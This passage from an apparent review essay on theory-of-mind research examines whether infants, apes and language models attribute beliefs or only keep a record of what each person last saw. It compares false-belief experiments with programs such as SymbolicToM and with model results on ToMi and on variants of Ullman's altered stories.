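In the first experiment, the 96 infants didn't need to understand identity. In one condition, two objects went into a box and both came out, so the infant knew that it was empty. On one trial a woman saw everything, and on the other she was out of the room when one of the objects came out. Across three such conditions, infants searched an average of 0.9 seconds longer when the woman should have thought that something was left in the box. The effect came from infants who had that trial first, who searched 2.3 seconds longer. Infants with the opposite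 order showed no reliable difference. When Kampis and Kovács compared only first trials, the difference was still significant, at 6.5 seconds versus 5.0. Keeping track of what the woman last saw in the box would be enough to produce this difference.

The second experiment used soft toys that become something else when turned inside out. The woman put a toy in the box. On one trial she left before her colleague took it out, transformed it and put it back, and on the other she saw this happen. She then returned and took out the toy in its new form. She should think that another toy was still in the box only if she had not seen the transformation.

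The infants also did two trials, without any difference in belief, that tested whether they themselves understood that one toy could have two appearances. The 32 who understood this searched 1.3 seconds longer when the woman should have thought that a toy was left. The other 32 showed no such effect, but the difference between the groups just missed significance (*p* = 0.052). This partly answers Zawidzki's worry that we can't interpret an identity test without knowing how the infant divides the world into objects.

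Kampis and Kovács argue that registration can't explain this result. That is true if registration keeps one entry per object, but a simple count of toys by appearance can explain it. When the woman missed the transformation, she saw the first toy go in and a different-looking one come out, so by her count the first is still inside. When she watched the transformation, she also saw the first toy come out, so by her count nothing is left. The infant needn't understand that the woman has two ways of thinking about one toy.

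Kampis and Kovács also accept that an infant might store the situation as the woman saw it more strongly than its own version, without attributing anything to her. They suggest that search time is a more sensitive measure than a choice between two boxes, which may explain why some toddlers failed to help correctly.

Hegedüs and Király describe another experiment by Kovács, in which 15-month-olds watched an agent hide an object in one of two places but couldn't see which. The infants later learned which place it was, and then someone moved the object while the agent couldn't see. The infants tended to search where the agent had hidden it. A record of what the agent last saw could produce this too, but it would need to include an entry for the agent having seen *something*, with the place filled in afterwards.

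### Adults reading about forks that are also spoons

In these experiments, the infants or toddlers had to work out what the other person believed. Yeung and Cheung (2024), in *Intensionality is more cognitively demanding than false belief in adults*, removed that step by stating the belief in the text. Their participants read in Chinese that the object on a chair was a fork, and that it was also a spoon. They then read that a man thought it was a fork or, in the false-belief version, a knife. Finally, they saw a picture of a spoon in a thought bubble and had to decide whether this was what he thought. The instructions made clear that he had only one belief about the object, so the correct answer was no in both versions.

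Someone who only stored "fork" or "knife" and compared it with the picture should find the two versions equally easy, but participants made more mistakes when the man knew one of the object's true identities. In two follow-up experiments, some participants instead read about properties, such as a tomato being both red and round.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Correct: he knows one of two true descriptions | Correct: he has a false belief |
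|---|---|---|---|
| 1, identities | 35 | 77% | 83% |
| 2, identities | 20 | 75% | 91% |
| 2, properties | 18 | 79% | 84% |
| 3, identities | 35 | 78% | 91% |
| 3, properties | 39 | 90% | 88% |

Yeung and Cheung explain this with Perner's theory of *mental files*, in which each way of thinking about an object has its own file. A reader who knows that the fork is a spoon has two linked files, and must remove one to represent what the man thinks. An object's properties are stored together in one file, so there is no second file to remove.

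The property trials test a simpler explanation, that readers assume someone who is right about an object in one respect knows everything else about it. If so, readers should wrongly accept "round" as well as "spoon". In the third experiment they didn't, but in the second the contrast between identities and properties was not significant.

Exclusions are a problem for the third experiment, whose main analysis used only 74 of the original 164 people. Those excluded included 26 for cheating and 48 who hadn't noticed the difference between sentences about what the man thought and other sentences. Response times didn't differ in the first two experiments, so the evidence comes only from errors. It suggests that adults bring their own knowledge of the object into the task and then have to keep it separate from the other person's view.

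Researchers disagree about when children understand that someone can know an object by one description but not another. Several studies put it at six or seven, well after children pass the moved-object task. Rakoczy and colleagues made the task easier with a pen that rattles. A puppet knows the object only as a pen. The experimenter then hides it in her hands, calls it a rattle and moves it to a new place while the puppet watches. Children who passed ordinary false-belief tasks usually said that the puppet would look for the pen in the old place. But that is also where the puppet last saw anything it knew as a pen, so a solver that stored only one last-seen location for each name would pass too.

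### Knowing without having looked

Beate Sodian and Heinz Wimmer tested whether children understand that people can form beliefs by inference, which a record of what someone last saw leaves out. In *Children's Understanding of Inference as a Source of Knowledge* (1987), a child and another person both learned that all the balls in a container were the same colour. One ball then went into a bag. The other person knew where it had come from but hadn't seen it go in. Four-year-olds could usually work out the hidden ball's colour themselves, yet they tended to deny that the other person knew it. Keenan and colleagues (1994), in *When Do Children Begin to Understand Logical Inference*, summarise the finding as showing that children recognise inference as a source of knowledge only from about six.

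We would expect this from a solver that fills an entry only when someone sees the object. Many of the children were also old enough to pass the moved-object task. A child can therefore correctly predict where Sally will search while still treating seeing as the only way to find something out.

Another explanation is that young children may use "know" in an unusual way. Saying that someone doesn't *know* the colour is also not the same as saying that they have no belief about it. Vrouxaki, Freeman and colleagues argue in *Inference neglect and ignorance denial* (1999) that an overextended rule that seeing is knowing can't fully explain children's answers, because children also claim to know things that they have neither seen nor inferred.

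Pillow, Hill and Boyce (2000), in *Understanding Inference as a Source of Knowledge*, asked children to rate how certain a puppet was about a toy's colour. Most four- to six-year-olds rated the puppet no more certain after it had inferred the colour or looked at the toy than after it had guessed. Since they didn't distinguish even looking from guessing, the rating task may have been too hard for them in general. Most eight- and nine-year-olds distinguished both looking and inferring from guessing.

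Adults clearly expect people to act on their inferences, and adults' first looks may reflect this too. In Lages and Scheel's card game, the second player has to infer which suit the first is collecting. This tests another proposed signature limit, that registration can't handle beliefs about someone else's mental state. The 45 adults predicted the second player's choices well and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, their first looks also reflected his beliefs. However, in the false-belief match the first player had twice taken cards of the wrong suit, so someone who expected the second player to copy those choices would also look at the correct card.

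### False photographs

A photograph is purely a stored record. It shows where a book was when somebody pressed the button, even if the book has since moved. In the notation for the record strategy, pressing the button sets *r*(camera, book) to *s*(book), and nothing changes the entry afterwards. Sean's entry works the same way, except that seeing the book sets it. Unlike Sean, a camera has no goals, makes no inferences and can't hear from a flatmate that the book has moved. If people predict what Sean will do by keeping a record, they should find the camera about as easy as Sean.

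Deborah Zaitchik's *When Representations Conflict with Reality* (1990) tested preschoolers with a photograph in place of a belief. The children watched someone take an instant photograph of a toy. The toy moved while the print was developing, and the children had to say where it would be in the picture. Three-year-olds tended to name the new place, as they do in the false-belief task. Preschoolers found the photograph task at least as hard as the false-belief task, so their difficulty might be with any out-of-date representation, not just beliefs.

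In *Domain Specificity in Conceptual Development* (1992), Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss found that most of the autistic children they tested failed the false-belief task but answered correctly about photographs. Typically developing four-year-olds did better with beliefs than with photographs. The autistic children could evidently remember an old location and connect it to the picture, so their difficulty with beliefs was not a general difficulty with keeping records.

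Perner and Susan Leekam objected that a "false" photograph correctly shows where the toy was when someone took the picture, whereas Sally's belief is about where the marble is now. A signpost that still points to something's old location is more like a false belief, because people use it to find where that thing is now.

Dermot Bowler and colleagues (2005) tried something similar with a toy train, asking children to predict its destination from a signal that could be wrong. Among both autistic and other children, those who succeeded with the train also tended to pass the false-belief task. The record strategy requires remembering the old location and predicting that something will act on it. The photograph task tests only the remembering, and the prediction may be what the autistic children found hard.

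In *People Thinking about Thinking People* (2003), Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher scanned the brains of adults reading short stories, some about false beliefs and others about out-of-date photographs. The temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back of each side of the brain, responded more strongly to the stories about beliefs. It responded much less to descriptions of what people looked like, so the presence of a person in the story doesn't explain the difference.

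The region may not be specific to thinking about minds, though. Jason Mitchell (2008) found overlapping activity on the right side when people shifted their attention in a task with no characters. Perner and colleagues (2006) found that the left side responded to misleading signs much as it did to false beliefs, while the right side responded more to beliefs. So the scans show that adults process belief stories differently from photograph stories, but they don't show what the difference is. Researchers have since given photograph stories to language models too.

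### Monkeys and apes

Rhesus monkeys seem to predict less than they could by keeping a record of what a person last saw. In work by Drew Marticorena, Santos and colleagues (2011), when a person had seen which box held some fruit, monkeys looked longer if she reached into the wrong one. When the fruit had moved without her seeing, they looked about equally long whichever box she chose. A monkey that kept a record should have expected her to reach into the box where she last saw the fruit.

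Daniel Horschler, Santos and Evan MacLean tested the awareness-relations theory more directly in *Do Non-Human Primates Really Represent Others' Ignorance?* (2019). Monkeys watched a person see fruit go into one of two boxes. Then, while the person couldn't see, either the fruit came out and went straight back in, or the box just opened and closed. Both times, the fruit ended up where the person had last seen it. The monkeys looked longer at a reach to the wrong box than to the right one when only the box had moved, but not when the fruit had moved. If they only kept track of what the person last saw, they should have looked longer at the wrong reach both times. The awareness theory explains the difference if moving the fruit breaks the person's relation to it and putting it back doesn't restore that relation.

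In 2021 the same researchers changed the hidden object instead of moving it. The monkeys still expected the person to find it after a change of colour, but not after a change of size and shape. A lack of difference in looking time is never decisive, and a moving piece of fruit might distract a monkey more than a moving lid does. Taketsugu Hayashi and colleagues (2020) reported that Japanese macaques looked towards the place where an agent falsely believed something was. That result fits a record better than it fits awareness relations.

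Great apes have given more positive results. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) found that apes watching a film looked towards the place where an actor had last seen what he was looking for. In 2019 Kano and colleagues let apes try out one of two barriers that looked the same from a distance, but up close one was opaque and the other see-through. The apes then watched an agent stand behind such a barrier while an object moved. Only the apes that had found their barrier opaque looked towards the object's original location.

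This is close to the test that Buckner proposed, because the apes used a newly learned cue to tell that someone couldn't see. A rule about familiar visible cues wouldn't explain why the two groups differed, since both saw the same film. But what the apes learned affects only whether they update their record of what the agent last saw, so the result doesn't show that they attribute beliefs rather than just keep that record.

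Adults showed no comparable effect in *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task*, where they had to use their own experience of a blindfold to work out what an agent could see. Her belief had no altercentric influence on them. Earlier altercentric effects may have come from social attention rather than reasoning about beliefs. Alternatively, drawing on one's own experience may take too much effort to happen spontaneously.

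### What an extended record would need

Most of these results count against the plain last-observation record, but a defender of the record could often match them with an addition.

| Result | Addition that would match it |
|---|---|
| Adults say that the actor will reach into the empty box for the blue robot | one entry per appearance |
| Infants search longer when someone missed a toy's transformation | a count of what went in and came out, by appearance |
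| Older children credit someone with knowledge of a ball they never saw | a rule that fills an entry with what the person could work out |
| Adults predict a card player's mistaken choice | a rule that players copy each other's suits |
| Autistic children pass with photographs and fail with beliefs | none to the record itself, but a reason why acting on an entry is harder to predict |
| Adults make more errors about a fork that is also a spoon | links between entries for the same object, which readers must then keep out of the other person's view |

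The first two additions are small, and a designer could write them down before the test. The rule for inference is different because the solver has to combine two things the other person knows and work out what she would conclude about the ball's colour. With balls of one colour, this takes a single short rule, but people can infer things from almost any combination of facts. A solver that did this with unfamiliar facts would be combining beliefs, not just keeping a longer record.

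## Why success on moved-object stories does not decide the question

When a child or an ape predicts where someone will search, researchers have to guess how they did it. But some computer systems answer moved-object questions by a procedure that somebody designed and anyone can read. One of these systems works almost exactly like the last-observation record and gets nearly every answer right.

### A program that keeps the records

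The system is called SymbolicToM, and its designers tested it on ToMi, a large set of computer-generated moved-object stories that Matthew Le and colleagues published in 2019. The stories combine six kinds of sentence, such as ones in which someone enters a room or moves an object, and include irrelevant characters and remarks as distractions. The questions cover what a character thinks, what one character thinks another thinks (second-order questions), and where the object really is or was at the start.

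*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes SymbolicToM, a program designed to work alongside an existing language model without further training. It keeps several *graphs*, or networks of facts such as "the celery is in the basket". One graph holds the real situation. Others hold each character's view of the situation and each character's view of another character's view. Suppose Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves the room, and Bob then moves it to a box. The program handles each sentence as follows.

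1. It works out what the sentence makes true ("the celery is in the box") and adds that to the graph of the real situation.
2. It finds the witnesses, which in these stories means everyone in the same room.
3. It adds the new fact to the witnesses' graphs and deletes any older fact that contradicts it.
4. It leaves everyone else's graph alone.

When someone enters a room, the program also copies what is there into that person's graph.

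To answer "Where will Alice look for the celery?", the program selects Alice's graph and collects the story sentences that the graph's facts came from. It then gives the language model only those sentences and the question "Where is the celery?" Because the program has turned a question about Alice into a question about a shorter story, the language model can answer it without reasoning about what she thinks.

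The second-order graphs are records too. The graph for what Bob thinks Alice thinks and the graph for what Alice thinks Bob thinks both change only when both characters witness something, so the two graphs are always identical. Real people's views of each other can differ. For example, if Bob secretly watches through a keyhole while Alice moves the celery, he knows where she thinks it is, but she thinks he missed the move. ToMi's stories include no secret watching, so this simplification causes no errors there.

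Sclar and colleagues compared several language models with and without the program, using 100 questions of each type.

| Language model | False belief: alone | False belief: with graphs | Second-order false belief: alone | Second-order false belief: with graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 25% | 96% | 26% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 95% | 9% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 73% | 94% | 64% | 89% |
| LLaMA-13B | 67% | 86% | 77% | 62% |

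Only LLaMA-13B's score fell, because of an optional last step that drops facts unrelated to anything in the question. Without that step, LLaMA-13B scored 96% on both kinds of false-belief question, and GPT-4 scored 100% and 98%. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) later tested SymbolicToM with five newer models. All five scored 97.7% on false-belief questions, so the choice of language model hardly matters once a program keeps the records.

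A record of what each character last saw is therefore enough for a nearly perfect score on ToMi. This is because, in ToMi's answer key, a character knows the object's new place if and only if they were in the room when it moved, which is also the rule for updating the record.

People don't always agree with ToMi's official answers. In one story, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver, still in the front yard, then moves an object out of a basket. Sclar and colleagues showed the story to 20 people. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% gave the official answer, that Ethan thinks it is in the basket. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did. Pantries are usually in or near kitchens, so people probably assumed that Ethan could see the apple arrive, while the official answer assumes he couldn't. A system that only tracks what each person last saw would give the same answers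 as these people if it had a better rule for deciding who saw what.

Some systems pass ToMi without even keeping a record of what someone last saw. Sclar and colleagues trained a smaller version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, and it answered 98.5% of the test's questions correctly. They then used the same kinds of sentence to write three new sets of stories, which added a second room, a third active character or four containers. The trained model scored 51%, 68% and 32% respectively, while GPT-4 with the graphs scored 100% on all three. The trained model had apparently learned the usual order of events in ToMi. New story structures are a good way to detect this, but a system that keeps records can handle them easily.

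Sclar and colleagues also explain that the program would handle speech by storing what someone says in the graphs of those who hear it. This is much like the rule for hearsay that a defender of the record might add. ToMi has no dialogue, so none of these scores depends on how the program handles speech.

### Removing what a character missed

SymbolicToM relies on rules written specifically for ToMi's sentences. Other methods, such as Jung and colleagues' PercepToM, get a similar effect by *context filtering*, in which the language model itself identifies what a character perceived and then answers from only that part of the story.

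In one example, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar with some boots in a cupboard. Lucas goes out to the porch, and Ella moves the boots to a pantry. PercepToM first prompts the language model to list which characters perceived the event in each sentence. A simple text search then keeps only the sentences whose lists include Lucas. Finally, the model uses the shortened story to answer where Lucas will look for the boots. That story no longer mentions the pantry, so the cupboard is the only place it gives for the boots.

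Jung and colleagues also used this division between working out what a character perceived and working out what the character believes as a result to find where language models go wrong. The eight models they tested, from 2023 and 2024, named the right perceivers for 78% of ToMi's sentences on average, and did about as well in false-belief stories as in true-belief ones. In another test, they gave the models the complete story with a correct list of perceivers for every sentence. The table shows how five of the models did on false-belief questions with that list, and also with the unperceived sentences removed.

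| Model | Story alone | Story with correct list of perceivers | Only the sentences the character perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 72% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 86% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 38% | 99% |
| Llama-3 70B | 80% | 32% | 98% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60% | 61% | 97% |

For these models, ignoring information that the character lacked seems to have been harder than working out who saw what. Jung and colleagues compare this to *inhibitory control*, the ability to suppress irrelevant information, which psychologists have linked to children's success on false-belief tasks. However, the researchers told the models that characters perceive everything in their own location and nothing elsewhere, which made working out who saw what easier than it would be in real life.

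In ToMi, the step from perception to belief only requires finding the last sentence about the boots that Lucas perceived, which is much simpler than attributing a belief to him. The text matching in PercepToM does most of this search without representing anything about Lucas. A model that fails at this step is therefore failing to use a record of what Lucas perceived, and using that record may be all that a successful model does.

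Filtering helped much less in true-belief stories, where there is little to remove. GPT-4o scored 64% without help and 66% with only the perceived sentences, but 100% with SymbolicToM. Jung and colleagues suspect that the wording of the question explains the difference, since with SymbolicToM the question is where the object is instead of where somebody will look. Perhaps asking where someone will look makes GPT-4o more likely to answer as if the person is mistaken.

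### A network that learned to predict agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of simulated agents in small grid mazes, without giving it a rule about what agents had witnessed. The agents had learned by trial and error to reach a star and then collect their favourite of four coloured objects. Each agent could see only the five-by-five square of cells around it, but could remember what it had seen before.

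ToMnet received a view of the whole maze, along with a record of an agent's behaviour in four earlier mazes and in the current maze up to a certain point. One part of the network summarised the agent's behaviour in the earlier mazes, another summarised the current maze so far, and a third predicted what the agent would do next. The network received no information about what an agent liked or how far it could see, so it had to learn this from behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others.

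The mazes also contained a version of the moved-object story. Whenever an agent reached the star, the four objects had a 10% chance of instantly swapping places. In the test, an agent passed its favourite object on the way to the star. The agent could see a swap only if the star was within two cells of the object's original place.

Agents that could see the swap became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old place, while those that couldn't were as likely to turn back as if nothing had happened. ToMnet predicted both results, even though its input included every swap. In a broader set of mazes, its predictions showed the same general pattern even when it had been trained without swaps. It also learned to infer from an agent's past behaviour roughly how far that agent could see.

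Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that ToMnet learned that agents act on their own representations of the world, even when these are wrong. That is a reasonable description, but ToMnet could have made the same predictions by storing only where the agent last had the object in view and an estimate of how far the agent could see. The agents got all their information from the square around them, so where an agent took an object to be depended on what had been in that square.

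ToMnet may have succeeded without even tracking what an agent last saw. It didn't learn a sharp limit to an agent's vision, and it predicted that distant swaps would have some influence on the agent's behavior. This could reflect uncertainty about what the agent could see. It could also come from a rule that changes far from an agent affect its next step less than nearby changes do, which ToMnet could have learned from training without swaps.

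In another experiment, the agents learned to report where they thought each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict their reports. It correctly predicted that agents with a smaller field of view would give more outdated reports after swaps. But the agents based these reports on what they had seen, so predicting them doesn't require more than a record of what they saw either. A better test would have let some agents learn from a bell or another agent about a swap they hadn't seen.

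### Language models and the Sean passages

We don't know what procedure language models use on these stories or, in most cases, exactly what they learned from. Trott and colleagues therefore wrote new stories that GPT-3 couldn't have seen before. The version they tested preferred the right location in 74.5% of the 192 passages. People, who each read one passage, were right 82.7% of the time.

The gap between GPT-3's score of 74.5% and the human score of 82.7% is less certain than it looks, because the human score depends on whom the researchers counted. Of 1,156 people, 513 gave a wrong answer to at least one of two check questions about the object's real location, and most of the wrong answers named neither place in the story. Without any exclusions, people scored 55.8%. When Trott and colleagues removed only the answers that named neither place, people scored 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3.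 Leaving out people who weren't paying attention makes sense, but GPT-3 also failed the check questions on 14% of items, and its score includes those items.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* repeated the test with 41 models whose internal parameters are public. For each passage, the researchers calculated

*L* = log *p*(old place) − log *p*(new place),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a word as the next one. A positive *L* means that the model prefers the old place. The researchers counted a model as sensitive to what Sean knows if its *L* was reliably higher when he had missed the move. Fourteen of the 41 models met this standard.

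A model can be sensitive in this sense and still give many wrong answers. If *L* is 3 when Sean missed the move and 1 when he saw it, his absence affects the model's output, but the model names the old place both times, which is wrong when he saw the move. The models' average accuracy was only 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. On average, accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for a tenfold increase in parameters.

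The researchers list the omission of closed commercial models among the study's limitations and note that the best of these would plausibly do better. Winnie Street and colleagues (2026) report adult-level performance by language models on higher-order tasks, which involve beliefs about beliefs. A perfect score on the Sean passages by one of the newest models would therefore be unsurprising. It would show that the model keeps track of who saw what more reliably than the 41 open models do, but not that it attributes beliefs, because an accurate record of what each character last saw would be enough to get the same score.

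### What the models' mistakes add

The models' mistakes are more informative than their correct answers. GPT-3 and the open models give the old place more often after "Sean thinks the book is in the" than after "Sean goes to get the book from the". A record of what Sean last saw would be the same in both cases, so it alone doesn't predict this difference.

People show the same bias. Some linguists have proposed that saying someone "thinks" something weakly implies that it isn't true, since otherwise the speaker would probably have said "knows". *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* suggests that a model could learn this association from word statistics, because "thinks" often accompanies doubtful or false claims in ordinary text. That explanation is simpler than supposing that models understand how belief differs from knowledge. The size of the bias in people was close to the middle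 of the range for the 41 models, but the effect of whether Sean had seen the move was larger in people than in any of the models.

The bias can also make a model look better at reasoning about false beliefs than it is. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* followed OLMo 2 models and an older family, Pythia, through their training. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models rose above chance on the false-belief passages, and only when the last sentence contained "thinks". Without that word, they scored below chance. Late in training, the largest model improved on some false-belief passages and, at about the same time, got worse on true-belief passages with "thinks". Later training to follow instructions improved its answers to the false-belief passages without "thinks".

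The same paper includes a test that a model keeping a clean record of what each character last saw would pass. Anna moves the book herself, so she always knows where it is, and her entry is "basket" in every version. Yet when the last sentence was about what the character in Anna's role thinks, the largest OLMo 2 model in the study gave more probability to the old place than to the new one. The gap was larger when the character in Sean's role had missed the move. A record has a separate entry for each character, so Sean's absence should not affect the answer about Anna.

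The model had trouble with other facts too. It could usually tell where the object was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it. But when it had to say who had first put the object in its old place, it tended to name the person who had moved it. A system that attributes beliefs to Sean and Anna, or just keeps a record for each of them, shouldn't confuse them in this way. This model seems to have learned several partial rules that give the right answer often enough to beat chance. Finding out whether better models have learned something more orderly will require studies of their internal states.

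### What each control excludes

Controls detect a shortcut by including versions of a story in which it gives the wrong answer. Each story in the Sean passages has 16 versions, and the table shows which shortcuts their controls detect.

| Control | Shortcut it catches | Shortcut's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sean sees the move in half of the versions | always name the old place, or always the new one | 50% |
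| Either place can come first in the text | name the place mentioned first | 50% |
| Either place can come last in the text | name the place mentioned last | 50% |
| The text mentions both places equally often | name the place mentioned more often | no preference |
| The last sentence has "thinks" or an action | old place after "thinks", new place after an action | 50% |

GPT-3 leaned towards the old place when a passage mentioned it first, but which place came last made no reliable difference. Trott and colleagues had balanced the order, so a preference for the first or last place mentioned could not produce an above-average score by itself. The last control made it possible to find the bias that comes with "thinks", which stories with only one kind of ending would have hidden.

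A solver that records where each person last saw each object would answer all 16 versions correctly. In the eight versions where Sean missed the move, the correct answer is the old place, which is also where he last saw the book. In the eight where he saw the move, both are the new place. The order of the words and the form of the last sentence don't affect the correct answer or the record. The same holds for the other 11 stories, so a program that read the passages correctly and kept perfect records would score 100%, well above the human participants.

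More controls of the same kind wouldn't help, because a control can separate two strategies only if they give different answers in at least one version. Balancing another detail of the wording, such as which character the text names first, would double the number of versions to 32, but *r*(Sean, book) would equal *c* in all of them.

Trott and colleagues discuss several ways to interpret a model's success. One is to credit language models with whatever ability we would infer from the same behaviour in infants or apes. Another is that language models cannot reason about minds, because they lack bodies, social lives or agency, so their success only shows that the test is flawed. A third is that the test may be valid for people but not for models. Trott and colleagues don't choose between these views. The argument from records doesn't depend on any of them, since it applies equally to a child,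 an ape or a language model that has been given only moved-object stories.

They do find promise in the philosopher Marta Halina's suggestion, made about animals, to test many different cues. If a solver treated closed eyes, an opaque barrier and a turned head all as situations in which someone can't see, that would be good evidence that it understands something general about seeing, especially if some of the cues were new to it. But as with the apes and their barriers, these cues would affect only whether the solver updates Sean's entry.

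## Tests in which the belief does not come from watching

To separate belief attribution from a record of what people last saw, a test needs stories in which that record is empty or wrong. Researchers have written quite a few such stories for language models, often for other purposes, and newer models do well on many of them. But for most of the stories, a short rule that adds only a little to the plain record gives the same answers as belief attribution.

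### A bag with the wrong label

In 1987 Perner, Leekam and Wimmer published a false-belief task in which nothing moves. In the usual version, a child learns that a crayon box contains sweets, then has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think is in it.

Michal Kosinski gave language models a written version in 2023. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate.

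Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. She has never seen the contents, so a record of what she last saw would have no entry for them. Copying an earlier state of the bag wouldn't produce the answer "chocolate" either, because the bag never held any. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) recounts that GPT-3.5, the best of the models Kosinski tested, gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of". It also correctly predicted that Sam would find popcorn when she opened the bag.

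A solver that only records what each person last saw can't pass this test, but it can with one more rule. When someone reads a label, the solver changes that person's entry for the contents to match the label. It can follow this rule without understanding why labels convince people, so it should answer incorrectly when Sam has a reason to ignore the label.

### Eight changes to two stories

Ullman gave Sam several such reasons. He also changed a moved-object story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is at school. The percentages in the table are the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to its preferred answer about what the character believes. The record's answers assume the solver correctly works out who can see what.

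| Change to the story | Record's answer | Correct answer | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | popcorn | chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | none | not chocolate | chocolate (98%) |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag contains popcorn | none | popcorn | chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | popcorn | chocolate (87%) |
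| Both containers are transparent | new place | new place | old place (94%) |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | new place | new place | old place (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him | old place | new place | old place (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | new place | new place | old place (99%) |

The results count against the idea that GPT-3.5 was keeping a record of what each person last saw. In five of the eight stories, such a record gives the correct answer and GPT-3.5 didn't. For example, Mark put the cat in the box himself, but GPT-3.5 answered that he thought it was in the basket. The record gives the wrong answer only in the story with the phone call, where GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. GPT-3.5 seems to have followed the usual pattern of such stories, in which people believe labels and look in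 the old place.

GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details unrelated to belief. When the bag was transparent, the model gave "popcorn" a 58% probability as the ending of "She loves eating", although its previous answer was that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate. Adding a space before one of the sentences made "chocolate" the more likely ending. Passing or failing on a single wording of a story is therefore weak evidence about whether a model attributes beliefs.

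Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average score. If a machine can multiply 5 by 5 and 3 by 7 but not 213 by 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. This is a fair argument against the claim that a model has a general method. However, a model could also fail because it lacks some other knowledge that the story requires. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, found that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes about transparent objects when the story added that the character could see through them.

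The phone call is the most useful of the eight changes for our question. Mark says he is *going to* move the cat, so when John returns, his belief is partly an expectation that Mark has done so. GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes when John asked Mark to move the cat and Mark agreed. John is in much the same position as Sean, who one evening expected Anna to have tidied away his book, except that Mark really does move the cat.

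That difference weakens the test because in seven of the eight stories, the correct answer about the character's belief is also the truth about the bag or the cat. A solver could pass them all by giving the usual answer to the usual story and stating the truth whenever the story contains something unusual. If Sam's friend had wrongly told her that the bag contained raisins, neither the label nor the bag's actual contents would give the right answer.

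### The same changes with newer models

Newer models may have learned from Ullman's published stories, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested four *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out their reasoning before answering. They also tested one of the four, a version of Claude, with its reasoning switched off.

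Each story came with two questions. A correct answer with correct reasoning earned 1, and a nearly correct one earned 0.5. The table shows the average over the two questions for the seven changes with reported scores.

| Change | Claude | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini | Claude, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box with a label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Character can't read | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
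| Trusted friend reveals the contents | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Character wrote the label | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Transparent containers, object moved | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object on the containers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone call about the move | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the new version of the phone call, Adu puts a flower in a chest and goes to school. Lin phones to say he will move it to a suitcase, and Adu believes him. A model that tracked only what Adu last saw would answer that he thinks the flower is in the chest. All four reasoning models got full marks, so they are doing more than that. But a model could also get full marks by using the rule for hearsay, or by naming the flower's real location, because Lin, like Mark, does what he said he would.

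Some of the errors had little to do with belief. In one story, a friend tells Jake that a shoe box labelled "Nike shoes" contains toys, and Jake believes him. The models then had to judge whether it was true that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, was delighted to find the box. DeepSeek R1 correctly reasoned that he shouldn't be, but then treated the sentence about his delight as part of the story and answered "true".

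Jake had put toys in the box and written the misleading label himself, but Claude without reasoning answered that he would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that he had just put the toys there. It could evidently use what Jake had seen and done, but not reliably. De Haan and colleagues take differences like this to mean that training in reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new way of thinking about minds.

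None of the models passed the two stories in which Adu could see the flower on his return. In one, Lin moves it from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, and in the other, from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues suggest that solving these stories requires picturing the room, which is easy for people but not for a language model.

The stories may also be at fault. They say that Adu enters the room and doesn't know what happened while he was away, but they never say that he looks around, so someone could reasonably answer that he will go to the chest first. In Ullman's test, GPT-3.5 still made mistakes when the story said that John looked carefully around the room, but the rerun doesn't include that wording. A solver that only kept a record of what Adu last saw would also give the official answer once it realised that he could see the flower. These failures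 are about who sees what, so they don't help us decide whether a solver attributes beliefs or only keeps a record.

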